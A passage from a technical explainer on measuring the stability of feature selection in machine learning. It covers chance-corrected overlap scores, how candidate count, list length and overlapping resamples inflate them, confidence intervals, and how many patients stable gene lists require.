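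Nogueira and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. They generated data with 100 features, of which 50 were relevant and strongly correlated with one another, and fitted an elastic net to 100 bootstrap samples. With the penalty λ set to 0.05, the stability was 0.34. With λ set to 0.76, the model selected around 50 features and the stability was 0.98. The average error was 14% with both penalties.

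With the stronger penalty, the model selected the whole relevant group in every refit and almost nothing else. Weaker penalties left more features in the model, including irrelevant ones that changed between refits. A method that always selected the 50 relevant features and added 25 of the useless ones at random would score 0.33. The higher stability in this experiment was evidence of better selection, but it depended on an elastic net's tendency to keep correlated features together. A method limited to five features couldn't have scored nearly as well unless something made it select the same five each time.

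#### (c) Useless columns

The number of candidate features changes the corrected score even when the selected sets stay the same. Suppose two refits each select five features and share three. With ten candidates, random sets would share 2.5 on average, and the corrected score is (3 − 2.5)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.20. With 1,000 candidates, random sets would share 0.025 on average, and the score is 0.60.

| Candidate features | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
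|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.60 |

This behaviour is reasonable if all 1,000 columns were serious candidates. The score is supposed to measure agreement beyond chance, and picking the same three features out of 1,000 is much less likely to happen by chance than picking the same three out of ten. But if 990 of the columns were obviously useless, the method still had only ten plausible features to choose from, and its choice among those ten was scarcely better than random.

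An analyst can therefore raise the score by adding columns that no refit will select, or lower it by removing such columns beforehand. Adding ten would raise the score in the running example from 0.52 to 0.61. Two studies of the same disease could report 0.60 and 0.20 because one counted every gene on the chip as a candidate and the other began with a shortlist. A fair comparison requires the same candidate features for every method. Schäfer and colleagues add up to as many columns of random noise as there are original features, but only to test whether methods reject them, which is separate from their stability calculation.

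As the number of candidate features grows, the corrected score approaches the raw Dice score, which is 0.60 here. In genomics, the correction often makes almost no difference. For example, two random lists of 20 genes out of 4,088 have an expected Dice score of 0.005. The correction matters most for ordinary tables with a few dozen columns, of which a model may use half.

These examples are also a reason for caution about fixed thresholds. Nogueira and colleagues show that their estimator is the same as Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how well several doctors agree when they sort patients into two categories. Here the refits take the place of the doctors, and the features take the place of the patients. They adopt a scale from research on rater agreement, which Schäfer and colleagues also use. Values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and higher values are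 excellent. On this scale, sharing three of five selected features is poor with ten candidates and intermediate to good with 20. The method in example (a) goes from excellent to poor when the analyst asks for 20 features instead of five.

### Trees, rules and linear models over 50 training sets

The number of features is especially important when some of the methods being compared use far more features than others. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) compared two algorithms for decision trees, two for rules and three for linear models (plain linear regression, ridge regression and the lasso). They published the study as *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2019).

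They used ten public datasets with between 208 and 581,012 examples and up to 166 features. They split each dataset into ten folds five times, training each model on nine folds and testing it on the tenth, which gave 50 models per method and dataset. They repeated the procedure with three ways of filtering the features beforehand and three ways of rebalancing the examples. For linear models, they counted every feature with a nonzero weight as used.

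Guidotti and Ruggieri's main stability score was the Pearson correlation between the rows of the table, the measure Nogueira and Brown recommended. It corrects for chance and equals Kuncheva's index when the sets are the same size. Across the datasets, linear models ranked as the most stable and decision trees were among the least stable. On a census dataset, the correlation for linear models was always very close to 1, with or without filtering. The ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse, with trees and rules at the top and linear models at the bottom. They concluded that stability and accuracy were conflicting objectives.

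That conclusion depends on how many features the linear models used. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. Unlike the lasso's penalty, this has almost no effect on a very small weight, so a feature with even a weak relationship to the answer normally keeps some weight. *Asymptotic Consistency and Generalization in Hybrid Algorithms of Regularized Selection* (2025) states that ridge "does not perform variable selection". Plain linear regression has no penalty and doesn't select features either. Guidotti and Ruggieri left it out of their plots because it behaved like ridge. Two of the three linear methods therefore had no mechanism for choosing features, and a method that uses every feature will use the same set whatever data it is trained on.

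The Pearson correlation between two rows of ones is undefined, as are the other corrected scores. A value close to 1 means either that the software assigned a value by convention or that a few features had a weight of exactly zero. A single column that never varies would be enough to produce such a weight, as in the example with 99 of 100 features. Neither explanation would show that ridge regression reliably finds the same important features.

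Filtering beforehand doesn't solve the problem. One filter kept the ten features whose averages differed most clearly between the classes. Ridge then used all ten, so its score measured the stability of the filter. A tree trained on the same ten could leave some out, so its selection could change even when the filter's didn't.

The lasso does select features, but the study used it with a penalty of 1.0, the default in the scikit-learn software library. With that library's formula, a feature can only help to predict a two-class answer coded as 0 and 1 if its standard deviation is at least 2. This rules out yes-or-no columns but not columns of ages or incomes. On such datasets, the units of measurement may have largely determined which features were selected, and the units stay the same however the examples are resampled.

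The published feature counts partly support this caution. Guidotti and Ruggieri plot the number of features used only for the census dataset. Across all their experiments, they also plot stability against the share of features used, and find no general relationship. Among models trained without filtering or rebalancing, however, more stable models tend to use more features. The same is true, more weakly, among linear models alone.

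In the same study, ridge looked almost perfectly stable when the score depended only on which weights were zero. For linear models, Guidotti and Ruggieri also ranked the features by the size of their weights and compared the rankings. This comparison is more informative about ridge because the rankings can change even when every feature stays in the model. By this measure, ridge was generally less stable than the lasso, which they attribute to the lasso's using fewer features.

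Guidotti and Ruggieri warn that a steady number of features gives a "distorted indication of stability", because two models can use the same number of features even when the features are very different. The count helps interpret an overlap score, but the overlap score is still needed to find out whether the features changed.

Some studies report both stability and the number of features used. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022) compares linear models and decision trees as explanations of single predictions. On one dataset, the tree was significantly more stable, although it used about nine features on average and the linear model used 146. If longer lists raised the score, they would have helped the linear model, which makes the tree's advantage more convincing. On another dataset, the linear model was much more stable, but it used 24 features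 and the tree used 17, so list length may explain at least part of the gap.

Schäfer and colleagues avoid the problem by making every method return the same number of features, so that no method scores higher merely because its lists have a different length. They repeat the comparison at five sizes for each dataset. The sizes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for 60 candidate features, and 4, 10, 32, 100 and 317 for 1,000. The lasso and the elastic net normally determine how many features to keep, but here they have to return a preset number. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how well such methods perform when used as intended.

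## What the refits share and how sure the score is

A stability score has two sources of error. An analyst runs only a limited number of refits, so another batch of resampled training sets would give a slightly different score. The training sets also all come from one dataset and share many examples, so the refits usually agree more than refits on fresh data would. Running more refits reduces the first error but not the second.

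### The error from a limited number of refits

Nogueira and colleagues assume that the rows of the table of refits are independent. The true stability is the score an analyst would get from each feature's true selection probability, θ_f, instead of its observed frequency:

Φ = 1 − (average of θ_f(1 − θ_f)) / [θ̄(1 − θ̄)]

Here θ̄ is the average probability over all *d* features. Because the estimator equals Fleiss' kappa, a result about kappa that the statistician Gwet published in 2008 applies to it. As the number of refits grows, the distribution of the estimates approaches a normal distribution centered on Φ. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore an approximate 95% confidence interval.

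The standard error is easy to calculate when every refit selects *k* features. For each refit, the analyst adds up the selection frequencies of the features it selected, then divides the total by *k*(1 − *k*/*d*). The standard error is the standard deviation of these results times 2/√*M*. In the running example, the totals are 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dividing that by 2.1 gives 0.12, and 2/√4 is 1, so the standard error is 0.12. The interval around the score of 0.52 runs from 0.29 to 0.76.

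The interval runs from "poor" (under 0.40) to "excellent" (over 0.75) on the rater-agreement scale that Fleiss and co-authors proposed in 2004, so four refits give almost no information about how stable the method is. They are also too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. With 100 refits and the same spread, the margin would be about ±0.05 instead of ±0.23.

To check the intervals, Nogueira and colleagues set the selection probabilities of 100 features so that the true stability was 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. For each value they generated 10,000 tables of 100 refits. The 95% interval contained the true stability in 94.3%, 93.8% and 94.0% of the tables, respectively. Results were similar with 10,000 features.

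An analyst can also use the standard errors to test whether two methods differ in stability. The test statistic is the difference between the scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For example, scores of 0.60 and 0.70 with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04 give 0.10/0.05 = 2.0, which is just significant.

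Detecting a small difference in stability takes many refits. In another simulation, the two methods had true stabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, and with 1,000 refits per method the test statistic had a median absolute value of 3.8. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of refits, *M*, so with 100 refits it would typically be about 1.2, and the analyst would usually miss the difference.

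Adding the squared standard errors is correct only if the two tables are independent. Analysts often run both methods on the same resampled training sets. If the two scores then tend to rise and fall together, the test is too conservative.

Nogueira and colleagues applied the test to the lasso and stability selection on four real datasets, with 100 bootstrap samples each. Stability selection had the higher score at every setting they tried. But on two of the datasets, the intervals at some settings were so wide that the difference wasn't significant.

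The labels "poor" and "excellent" are only a rough guide, because the cutoffs are not based on research on feature selection. Yu et al., in *A Stability Evaluation of Feature Ranking Algorithms*, use the same scale but in one setting count algorithms as stable if they score 0.55 or higher. Raters also normally judge cases separately, whereas refits can have overlapping training sets. This overlap makes agreement between refits weaker evidence of reliability, similarly to agreement between two doctors who conferred before judging a case.

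### What more refits cannot fix

The simulations drew every row independently from the true probabilities, whereas bootstrap refits are independent draws only from the possible resamples of one dataset. With 10,000 refits, the interval would be very narrow, but it would describe agreement between resamples of that dataset. Kalousis and his co-authors define stability in terms of fresh training sets from the same source, and agreement between those can be quite different.

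A simulation in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows a related gap for single features. Researchers can simulate as many fresh datasets as they like and count how often the lasso selects a feature to estimate its true selection probability. The average selection frequency in bootstrap samples differed systematically from this probability. The bias was about the same with subsamples instead of bootstrap samples, and across a range of penalties. Running more refits wouldn't remove it, because it is a bias in the average.

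Researchers have the same difficulty when they compare the accuracy of two algorithms by cross-validation, because the training sets overlap. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that increases the variance of the average difference. If *s*² is the variance of the differences over *R* refits, the usual variance of their average is *s*²/*R*. The corrected one is

*s*² × (1/*R* + test set size / training set size)

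*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, which have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The usual calculation gives a *t* statistic of 4.4, which looks decisive, but the corrected one gives 1.73, with a *p*-value of 0.091. The correction includes the ratio of test to training examples, which is 1/9 however many refits there are. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, even unlimited refits would therefore raise *t* only to 1.88. The guide describes the correction as approximate.

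The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) offers this correction for feature importance scores, which it calculates from differences in prediction error. The interval that Nogueira and colleagues derive for stability has no corresponding term and covers only the error from using a limited number of refits.

### How much data two refits share

Suppose two refits use random subsets of *n* examples from a pool of *N*. Each example in one subset has a probability of *n*/*N* of also being in the other, so the subsets share *n*²/*N* examples on average. Two subsets of 500 examples from a pool of 1,000 share 250 on average, or 50% of each, and two subsets of 900 share 810, or 90%.

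In cross-validation, each training set leaves out a different fold. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, or 89%. With five folds, they share three of four, or 75%. Guidotti and Ruggieri's 50 training sets came from five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, so any two of them shared about 90% of their examples.

Each example has a 63.2% chance of appearing in a bootstrap sample. Two samples are drawn independently, so the chance that an example appears in both is 0.632², or about 40%. Two bootstrap samples from 1,000 examples therefore share about 400 of them, which is 40% of the original dataset but 63% of the distinct examples in each sample.

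### Why shared data raises the score

Every training set contains accidental patterns. If gene A happens to look more useful than gene B among the shared patients, both refits will tend to select A, even if B would look more useful in a new group of patients.

To see how this affects agreement, hold the shared examples fixed and draw the remaining ones afresh for each refit. A given feature now has the same probability *q* of selection in both refits, and the two selections are independent, so both refits select it with probability *q*². For other sets of shared examples, *q* will be higher or lower. Its average is the feature's overall selection probability θ, and the average of *q*² is

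θ² + variance of *q*

With disjoint training sets, no shared examples make *q* vary, so the probability that both refits select the feature is θ². Sharing examples can raise this probability but never lower it. Suppose that θ is 0.5, and that the shared examples are equally likely to raise *q* to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Both refits then select the feature with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 instead of 0.25, although each refit still selects it half the time.

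The increase is largest when the features a method must choose between are equally useful. Suppose a method must pick one of two such features and picks the one with the higher average score in the training set. Across fresh datasets, it picks each feature half the time. If two large training sets of equal size share a fraction *s* of their examples, the gap between the features' scores in one set has a correlation of *s* with the gap in the other. If the gaps are normally distributed, both refits choose the same feature with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*s*)/180°.

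| Training sets | Shared examples | Probability of the same choice | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Random halves | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 75% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 89% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With ten-fold cross-validation, a method that chooses between two equally useful features scores 0.70. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it subtracts only the overlap expected between independent random selections. Bootstrap samples would give about the same results as random halves. Two bootstrap samples have a larger share of their distinct examples in common than two random halves do, but the repeated examples make each average noisier, so the correlation between the averages is again about 0.5.

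Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, used real data to measure how sharing examples between training sets affects stability. Their procedure creates training sets of equal size, any two of which differ by exactly *p* examples. Because the size stays fixed, changes in the stability score reflect the amount of sharing. They tried four classifiers on seven gene datasets, and in all 28 combinations stability fell as *p* rose, while accuracy hardly changed.

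They describe the decline as roughly hyperbolic, steep at first and then levelling off. The coin-toss example behaves similarly. Replacing the first 1% of the examples lowers the corrected score from 1 to 0.91, while going from 50% to 51% lowers it by less than 0.01. So a study whose training sets differ by only a few examples measures the steepest part of the curve, where the exact amount of sharing affects the score most.

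### Overlapping sets, disjoint halves and separate studies

The practical question is which design best predicts what will happen when another research group collects its own data. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) tested this in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*, using four breast cancer datasets of 125 to 286 patients to predict whether the cancer would return and spread. Every method selected 100 of 12,065 genes, and the score was the fraction of genes that two lists shared. Two random lists would share less than 1% of their genes, so correcting for chance would barely change the results.

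They compared lists from three kinds of training sets:

- two subsets of one dataset that shared 80% of their patients
- two disjoint halves of one dataset
- two complete datasets from separate studies

They repeated the first two comparisons 20 times on each dataset. All four studies had used the same type of gene chip, so differences in equipment couldn't explain a lack of agreement.

The results for disjoint halves closely resembled those for separate studies, while the results for overlapping subsets differed from both. Haury and colleagues concluded that disjoint halves were the best guide to how a method would behave between studies, and that stability measured on overlapping subsets could be untrustworthy. They found the same pattern when they compared the selected genes' biological functions rather than the genes themselves. They attributed the overlapping subsets' high agreement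 on functions mainly to the shared patients.

The choice of design also changed a conclusion about ensembles. One of the methods, recursive feature elimination, starts with all the genes and repeatedly discards those that contribute least to a linear classifier. Its ensemble version runs on 50 bootstrap samples of the training set and merges the rankings. When the training subsets overlapped by 80%, the ensemble was more stable than a single run, as earlier researchers had found. The gain seemed to vanish with disjoint halves and with separate studies. A researcher who used only overlapping subsets would have recommended about 50 times as much computation for an improvement that didn't carry over to new patients.

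The overlapping subsets could agree more than the disjoint halves partly because they may be larger. Two subsets that share 80% of their patients can each contain up to 83% of the dataset, whereas two disjoint halves can each contain at most 50%. Size is unlikely to explain most of the higher agreement, since the separate studies used all their patients and still gave results like those of the disjoint halves.

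Other researchers have found that ensembles can improve stability even when the compared samples don't overlap. In 2014, Dernoncourt, Hanczar and Zucker, in *Stability of Ensemble Feature Selection on High-Dimension and Low-Sample Size Data*, split each of five gene datasets into random halves 50 times and compared the two halves of each split. Averaging each gene's score over 40 bootstrap samples made recursive feature elimination more stable on all five datasets. On colon cancer data, for example, its chance-corrected stability score rose from 0.45 to 0.59. Averaging the genes' ranks instead helped on only two datasets. The result of Haury and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to every ensemble, but it is a good reason to test any claimed gain on disjoint data.

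### What disjoint training sets cost

Two disjoint training sets can each hold at most half the data. In the smallest of the four breast cancer datasets, that left 62 patients in each set for selecting among 12,065 genes. Disjoint halves are independent samples from the same source, so their agreement is an unbiased estimate of stability at half the sample size, but an analyst usually wants to know the stability at the full size.

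Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, make the same distinction for selection frequencies. They propose a version of stability selection that uses pairs of disjoint half-size subsamples. The resulting frequencies are unbiased estimates of the selection probabilities at half the sample size, but are generally biased estimates of those at the full sample size.

The stability score from disjoint halves is probably too low for a model trained on all the data. Haury and colleagues tested this kind of agreement with the *t*-test, which ranks genes by how clearly their average activity differs between two groups of patients. They found more agreement between separate studies than between disjoint halves, which they attribute to the larger training sets in the comparison between studies. To estimate stability at the full size, an analyst has to measure it at several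 smaller sizes and extrapolate. The resulting growth curve is misleading if the training sets overlap more as they grow.

A single split gives only one pair of refits, so analysts usually repeat it with different random halves. They should then compare only the two halves of the same split. Fifty splits produce 100 refits and 4,950 possible pairs, but only the 50 pairs from the same split are sure to have no training examples in common. Halves from different splits share 50% of their examples on average, so entering all 100 refits into the usual formula would bring back the overlap.

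Repeating the split also doesn't make the 50 comparisons independent, since they all use the same patients. Repetition averages out the random variation from how the patients were divided, but the score still depends on which patients were in the study. To measure how much it depends on them, researchers need several datasets from separate groups of patients, and Haury and colleagues had only four.

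## What happens as the training set grows

Stability usually rises with the training set size, *n*. How fast it rises depends largely on how close the competing features are to one another. But a published curve can also rise because the training sets overlap more as they grow, or because the models use more features.

### Telling two features apart

Suppose a method ranks features by their correlation with the outcome, and two features have true correlations of 0.12 and 0.10. In a training set of *n* examples, each measured correlation has a random error with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). With 100 examples that is 0.14, seven times the true gap of 0.02, so the method ranks the two features in the correct order only slightly more than half the time.

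The method ranks the pair correctly with probability *p*, which is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 0.02 × √(*n*/2). Two refits on disjoint training sets agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If the method selects only the higher-ranked of the two features, its average chance-corrected score is (2*p* − 1)².

| Training set size | Correct ranking | Two disjoint refits agree | Corrected score |
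|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 56% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

With 1,000 examples, the method is right two times out of three, but its refits agree only slightly more often than chance. The stability score grows roughly in proportion to *n* while it is low. Halving the gap between the features quadruples the number of examples needed, so with a pair 0.01 apart, the method would need 40,000 examples to be right 92% of the time.

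More data never resolves an exact tie. If both features have a true correlation of 0.10, each ranks first half the time at any *n*, and the corrected score for disjoint refits stays at 0.

The table assumes independent errors. Strongly correlated features tend to have errors in the same direction, and these partly cancel when the features are compared. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, 1,000 examples would be as good as 10,000 in the table. But such features also tend to be about equally useful, so the gap the method has to detect is usually smaller.

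### A rule list that converges

For some interpretable models, researchers have proved that the selection stabilizes as the training set grows. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that builds a short list of rules from a random forest, which combines many trees grown on random subsamples of the data. On *Titanic* passenger data, one of its rules gives men a 19% chance of survival and everyone else 74%.

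SIRUS divides each numerical feature's values into equal-sized groups, typically ten, and lets the trees split only at the boundaries between groups. It then calculates the share of trees that contain each rule and keeps the rules whose share exceeds a threshold, *p*₀. After removing redundant rules, it averages the predictions of the rest.

Bénard and colleagues prove that each rule's share of the trees approaches a fixed value as *n* grows. The probability that SIRUS selects exactly the rules whose limiting share is above *p*₀ therefore approaches 1, and so does the Dice score between lists from two independent samples. The result requires that:

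- the subsample for each tree grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of the dataset
- the number of trees grows without limit
- the features have continuous distributions with no gaps
- *p*₀ does not exactly equal any rule's limiting share

The last condition excludes the case where a rule's limiting share is exactly *p*₀, because its measured share could then keep landing on either side of the threshold. A share very close to *p*₀ satisfies the condition, but SIRUS may need a very large dataset to select or reject that rule consistently, and the theorem doesn't give the *n* at which the lists become similar.

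A tie between two possible splits is less of a problem for SIRUS than for a method that fits a single tree. Some trees in the forest use one split and some use the other, so the share of trees containing each rule can still approach a fixed value as the training set grows.

The proof depends on limiting where the trees can split. Ordinary trees can split halfway between any two neighbouring values in the training set. With continuous features, two independent samples have zero probability of producing exactly the same split, so the rule lists would score 0 at any *n*, as Bénard and colleagues point out. For example, one tree might split on a fare of £10.50 and another on £10.52. A score that compared only the features would count this as agreement.

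On the *Titanic* dataset of 887 passengers, SIRUS produces seven rules, and the lists from two cross-validation folds have five or six rules in common on average. That is encouraging for such a small dataset, but two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share 89% of their examples, whereas the theorem applies to independent samples.

### Why gene lists need so many patients

In the early 2000s, several research groups published lists of genes that predicted whether a cancer would return or spread. The lists had very few genes in common, even for the same type of patient. *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006) calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to have a typical overlap of 50%.

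No study had that many patients, so they relied on a statistical model. The model transforms each gene's true correlation with the outcome, ρ, into ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). For small correlations this is almost the same as ρ, but its measurement error is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3) whatever the gene's true value. The model assumes that the genes' true values come from a normal distribution and that their errors are independent. Each study measures the genes with new errors and lists those with the largest absolute measured values.

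If a gene's selection probability is θ, two studies with different patients both list it with probability θ². When each list has *k* genes, the expected fraction they share is the sum of θ² over all genes, divided by *k*.

For example, suppose that there are 10,000 genes, that their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each study lists the top 100. The model gives:

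| Patients per study | Standard deviation of the error | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 24% |
| 3,600 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 69% |

With 100 patients, the errors are twice as large as the typical true value, so most of the listed genes are there by chance. With 10,000 patients, the studies' lists share the strongest genes but still differ near the cutoff. The true values of the genes around 100th place are only about 0.0002 apart, so an error of 0.01 easily reorders them.

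Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, challenges the model's assumptions. He proves that if the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution, no pair of genes can be certain to be uncorrelated. Independent draws would occasionally give both genes in a pair a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, which is impossible if the two genes are uncorrelated. He also proves that if the data themselves are normally distributed, the measurement errors can't always be independent.

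This hardly matters for a single pair of genes, because correlations of 0.9 would be extremely rare, but it matters more with thousands of genes. If genes are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with the outcome can add up to at most 1. In the example above they add up to about 25, so many of the genes must be correlated with one another, and their errors would be correlated too.

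Jacobovic also argues that the model's assumptions are hard to check. Ein-Dor and colleagues looked at whether the measured values were normally distributed. Jacobovic simulated 20,000 uncorrelated genes, of which only 100 affected the outcome, each with a true correlation of 0.1. The measured values looked normally distributed even though the true values were all either 0 or 0.1. When he applied the model to these data at sample sizes from 600 to 1,200, it underestimated the share of genes that a study would select correctly, and so overestimated the number of patients needed.

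The model fails here because it spreads the signal over all the genes. A normal distribution with the same variance would give the strongest genes true values of 0.02 to 0.03 instead of 0.1, making them much harder to find.

Even in Jacobovic's example, a stable list requires a large study. With about 900 patients, roughly half the genes in a top-100 list would affect the outcome. Two independent lists would then share only about a quarter of their genes, because a gene has to make both lists. A 50% overlap would require about 1,400 patients. The example also favours stability, since the 100 genes determine the outcome completely and are all clearly stronger than the rest. His objections are a good reason to distrust any exact figure from the model, but they don't show that a few hundred patients would be enough.

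### Overlap measured on real patients

In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) pooled eight breast cancer datasets from the same type of gene chip, which gave 1,372 patients with known survival. For each sample size from 100 to 600 patients, Kim drew 200 random samples from the pool and listed the 100 genes most clearly associated with survival in each. The average overlap between two lists rose from 1.33% with 100 patients to 16.56% with 600.

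Kim describes the increase as linear and considers it good support for the earlier calculation, which predicted an overlap of 20% with 500 to 800 patients and 50% with 2,000 to 3,000.

van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues (2008), in *Pooling breast cancer datasets has a synergetic effect on classification performance*, avoided shared patients. They had six datasets of 62 to 193 patients, also from one type of chip. They compared gene lists from single datasets, then from pooled pairs and pooled triples, and used only comparisons in which the two sides had no patients in common.

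| Datasets on each side | Average patients on each side | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One | 120 | 1.8% |
| Two | 241 | 8.1% |
| Three | 362 | 13.1% |

They used the same selection procedure throughout, so neither the choice of chip nor the method could explain the poor agreement between single datasets. When they analysed only patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors, or only those whose tumours didn't, most genes still appeared on only one list. They concluded that small samples were the most likely cause.

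Their curve is better evidence than Kim's that agreement between separate groups of patients really increases. But part of the increase could come from mixing datasets rather than from adding patients. Two single datasets may come from hospitals that treat quite different people, while a pool of three averages over some of those differences, so two such pools may resemble each other more.

### Growing training sets that share more data

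When researchers draw all their training sets from one pool of *N* examples, two sets of size *n* share *n*/*N* of their examples on average. In Kim's study, the average overlap was 7% with 100 patients and 44% with 600. As shown earlier, shared data raises agreement even if the method is no better at telling features apart.

A method that picks one of two equally useful features should have a corrected score of 0 at any training set size, but on training sets drawn from Kim's pool it would score 0.05 with 100 patients and 0.29 with 600. Any curve of this kind ends at a perfect 1 for a deterministic method, however poor, because training sets that include the whole pool (here, 1,372 patients) are identical.

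The model of 10,000 genes gives a rough idea of how much shared patients raise the overlap between gene lists. At *n* = 100, sharing 7% of the patients raises the expected overlap from 2% to 3%. At *n* = 600, sharing 44% raises it from 15% to 30%. If Kim's data behaved similarly, shared patients would account for about half of the overlap at 600 patients. Kim's results would then support the claim that stable lists need thousands of patients, but their match with the predicted numbers would be partly a coincidence.

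When training sets share most of their patients, even a very small study can appear to select genes stably. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* reports an analysis that repeatedly drew 77 of 96 patients and listed the top 70 genes each time. Two lists shared 33.7 genes on average, or 48%, but any two draws share about 80% of their patients. The single datasets of van Vliet and colleagues were somewhat larger on average but had no patients in common, and their gene lists overlapped by 1.8%. List lengths and hospitals also differed, so shared patients aren't the only possible reason for the gap.

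Comparing a growing sample with the full dataset has the same weakness. *N-Gene and T-Gene deregulation networks*, a recent study of prostate cancer, enlarged each of ten samples from 52 tumours to 468 and compared the selected genes with those selected from all 499. The share of the full-cohort genes recovered approached 100% as the samples grew, but the largest samples contained 94% of the tumours. With that much overlap, even a chance choice between two equally useful features would usually match the full-cohort choice: 75% of the time with half the tumours, and 92% with 468. When the enlarged samples were compared with a reference set of 52 tumours instead, recovery levelled off near 75%.

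Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the proportion of shared examples constant. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* split about 800 people into two groups and drew smaller samples within each, so the two samples had no one in common at any size, from 150 people each to about 400. Bootstrap samples share a nearly constant proportion of their examples as the dataset grows, though this overlap still makes every score too high.

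### Models that use more features as data grows

Larger training sets often lead to longer lists of features. A method that tests each feature for statistical significance detects weaker effects when it has more examples, and tuning by cross-validation may select a larger model. Raw overlap scores can then rise by chance alone. If a random selector goes from choosing 10 of 100 features to choosing 50 as the training set grows, its average Dice score rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

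van Vliet and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of genes. Lists from single datasets had around 50 genes, those from five or six pooled datasets had more than 100, and the list from all six had 127. Chance explains little of their rising overlap, because two random lists of 100 genes out of 12,000 would share less than 1%. The overlap also became more statistically significant with pooling, by a test that takes the list lengths into account.

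Chance produces more overlap when there are few candidate features. *ARISE (2026)*, which presents a selection method for small biomedical datasets, reports strong overlap on a dataset with 45 features and notes that "selecting 35 features naturally increases agreement across folds". Two random sets of 35 features drawn from those 45 would have a Dice score of 0.78 on average.

Correcting for chance removes only part of the problem. In the earlier example with 50 interchangeable features, the corrected score rose from 0.11 to 0.67 when the method selected 40 features instead of 10. If the number of selected features grew like this as *n* increased, the curve would look like steady learning, even though the method would still be choosing at random among the relevant features.

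A longer list can also be a real improvement. Suppose that 1,000 genes truly differ between healthy and diseased tissue, and that a small study finds a random 200 of them and no others. Two such studies share 40 genes on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11. If larger studies find 800 of the genes each, the similarity is about 0.67. The similarity rises because the larger studies find more of the real differences. The small studies score low even though every gene they found was correct.

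Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, found something like this in real data. They drew 18,000 small cohorts from 18 gene-activity datasets, with 3 to 15 samples for each of the two conditions compared, such as tumour and normal tissue. Results from small cohorts usually agreed poorly. But in 10 of the 18 datasets, cohorts with more than five samples per condition had high median precision, meaning the full dataset confirmed most of the genes they found.

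Both distortions can affect their growth curves, because the number of selected genes depends on a significance test and the cohorts can share samples. In the smallest dataset, which has 39 samples per condition, two cohorts of three would share 8% of their samples on average, and two cohorts of 15 would share 38%. In the largest dataset, the figures are 2% and 9%. A steeper curve in the smaller dataset therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that its genes were easier to identify.

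The effect of extra data on stability is clearer when the lists of selected features stay short. *Universal Feature Selection for Simultaneous Interpretability of Multitask Datasets* (Raymond, Saldinger and colleagues, 2024) combined seven chemistry datasets and looked for features that help predict all their outcomes. Its method, which penalizes each new feature, selected about ten "universal" features from more than 1,200 candidates. Over 100 randomized runs, its stability was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for a similar tree-based method on a single nanoparticle dataset. This was comparable to the stability on a protein dataset with ten times as many samples.

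Random sets of ten features from so many candidates would overlap by less than 1%, so a long list can't explain the 0.36. However, the comparison involves different datasets and methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of *n*. List length still needs checking, because the same method generally selected fewer of the features specific to one dataset when that dataset was small. Raymond and colleagues attribute this to weak relationships being detectable only with more data.

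### Recent comparisons across sample sizes

Schäfer and colleagues avoided both distortions in their 2026 benchmark by fixing the number of selected features, correcting for chance and using bootstrap samples. Most methods were stable on datasets with many examples per feature and became less stable as that ratio fell. For classification problems, the researchers counted only examples from the smallest class, because records from 10,000 patients contain little information about a disease that only 20 of them have.

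However, their results compare 71 different datasets rather than following one dataset as it grows. Datasets with many examples per feature may also have fewer redundant features or stronger signals. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* found that linear and tree-based classifiers gave more consistent explanations on large datasets, but that the same method's stability could vary greatly between datasets regardless of their size. One would expect this if the gaps between features matter as much as the number of examples.

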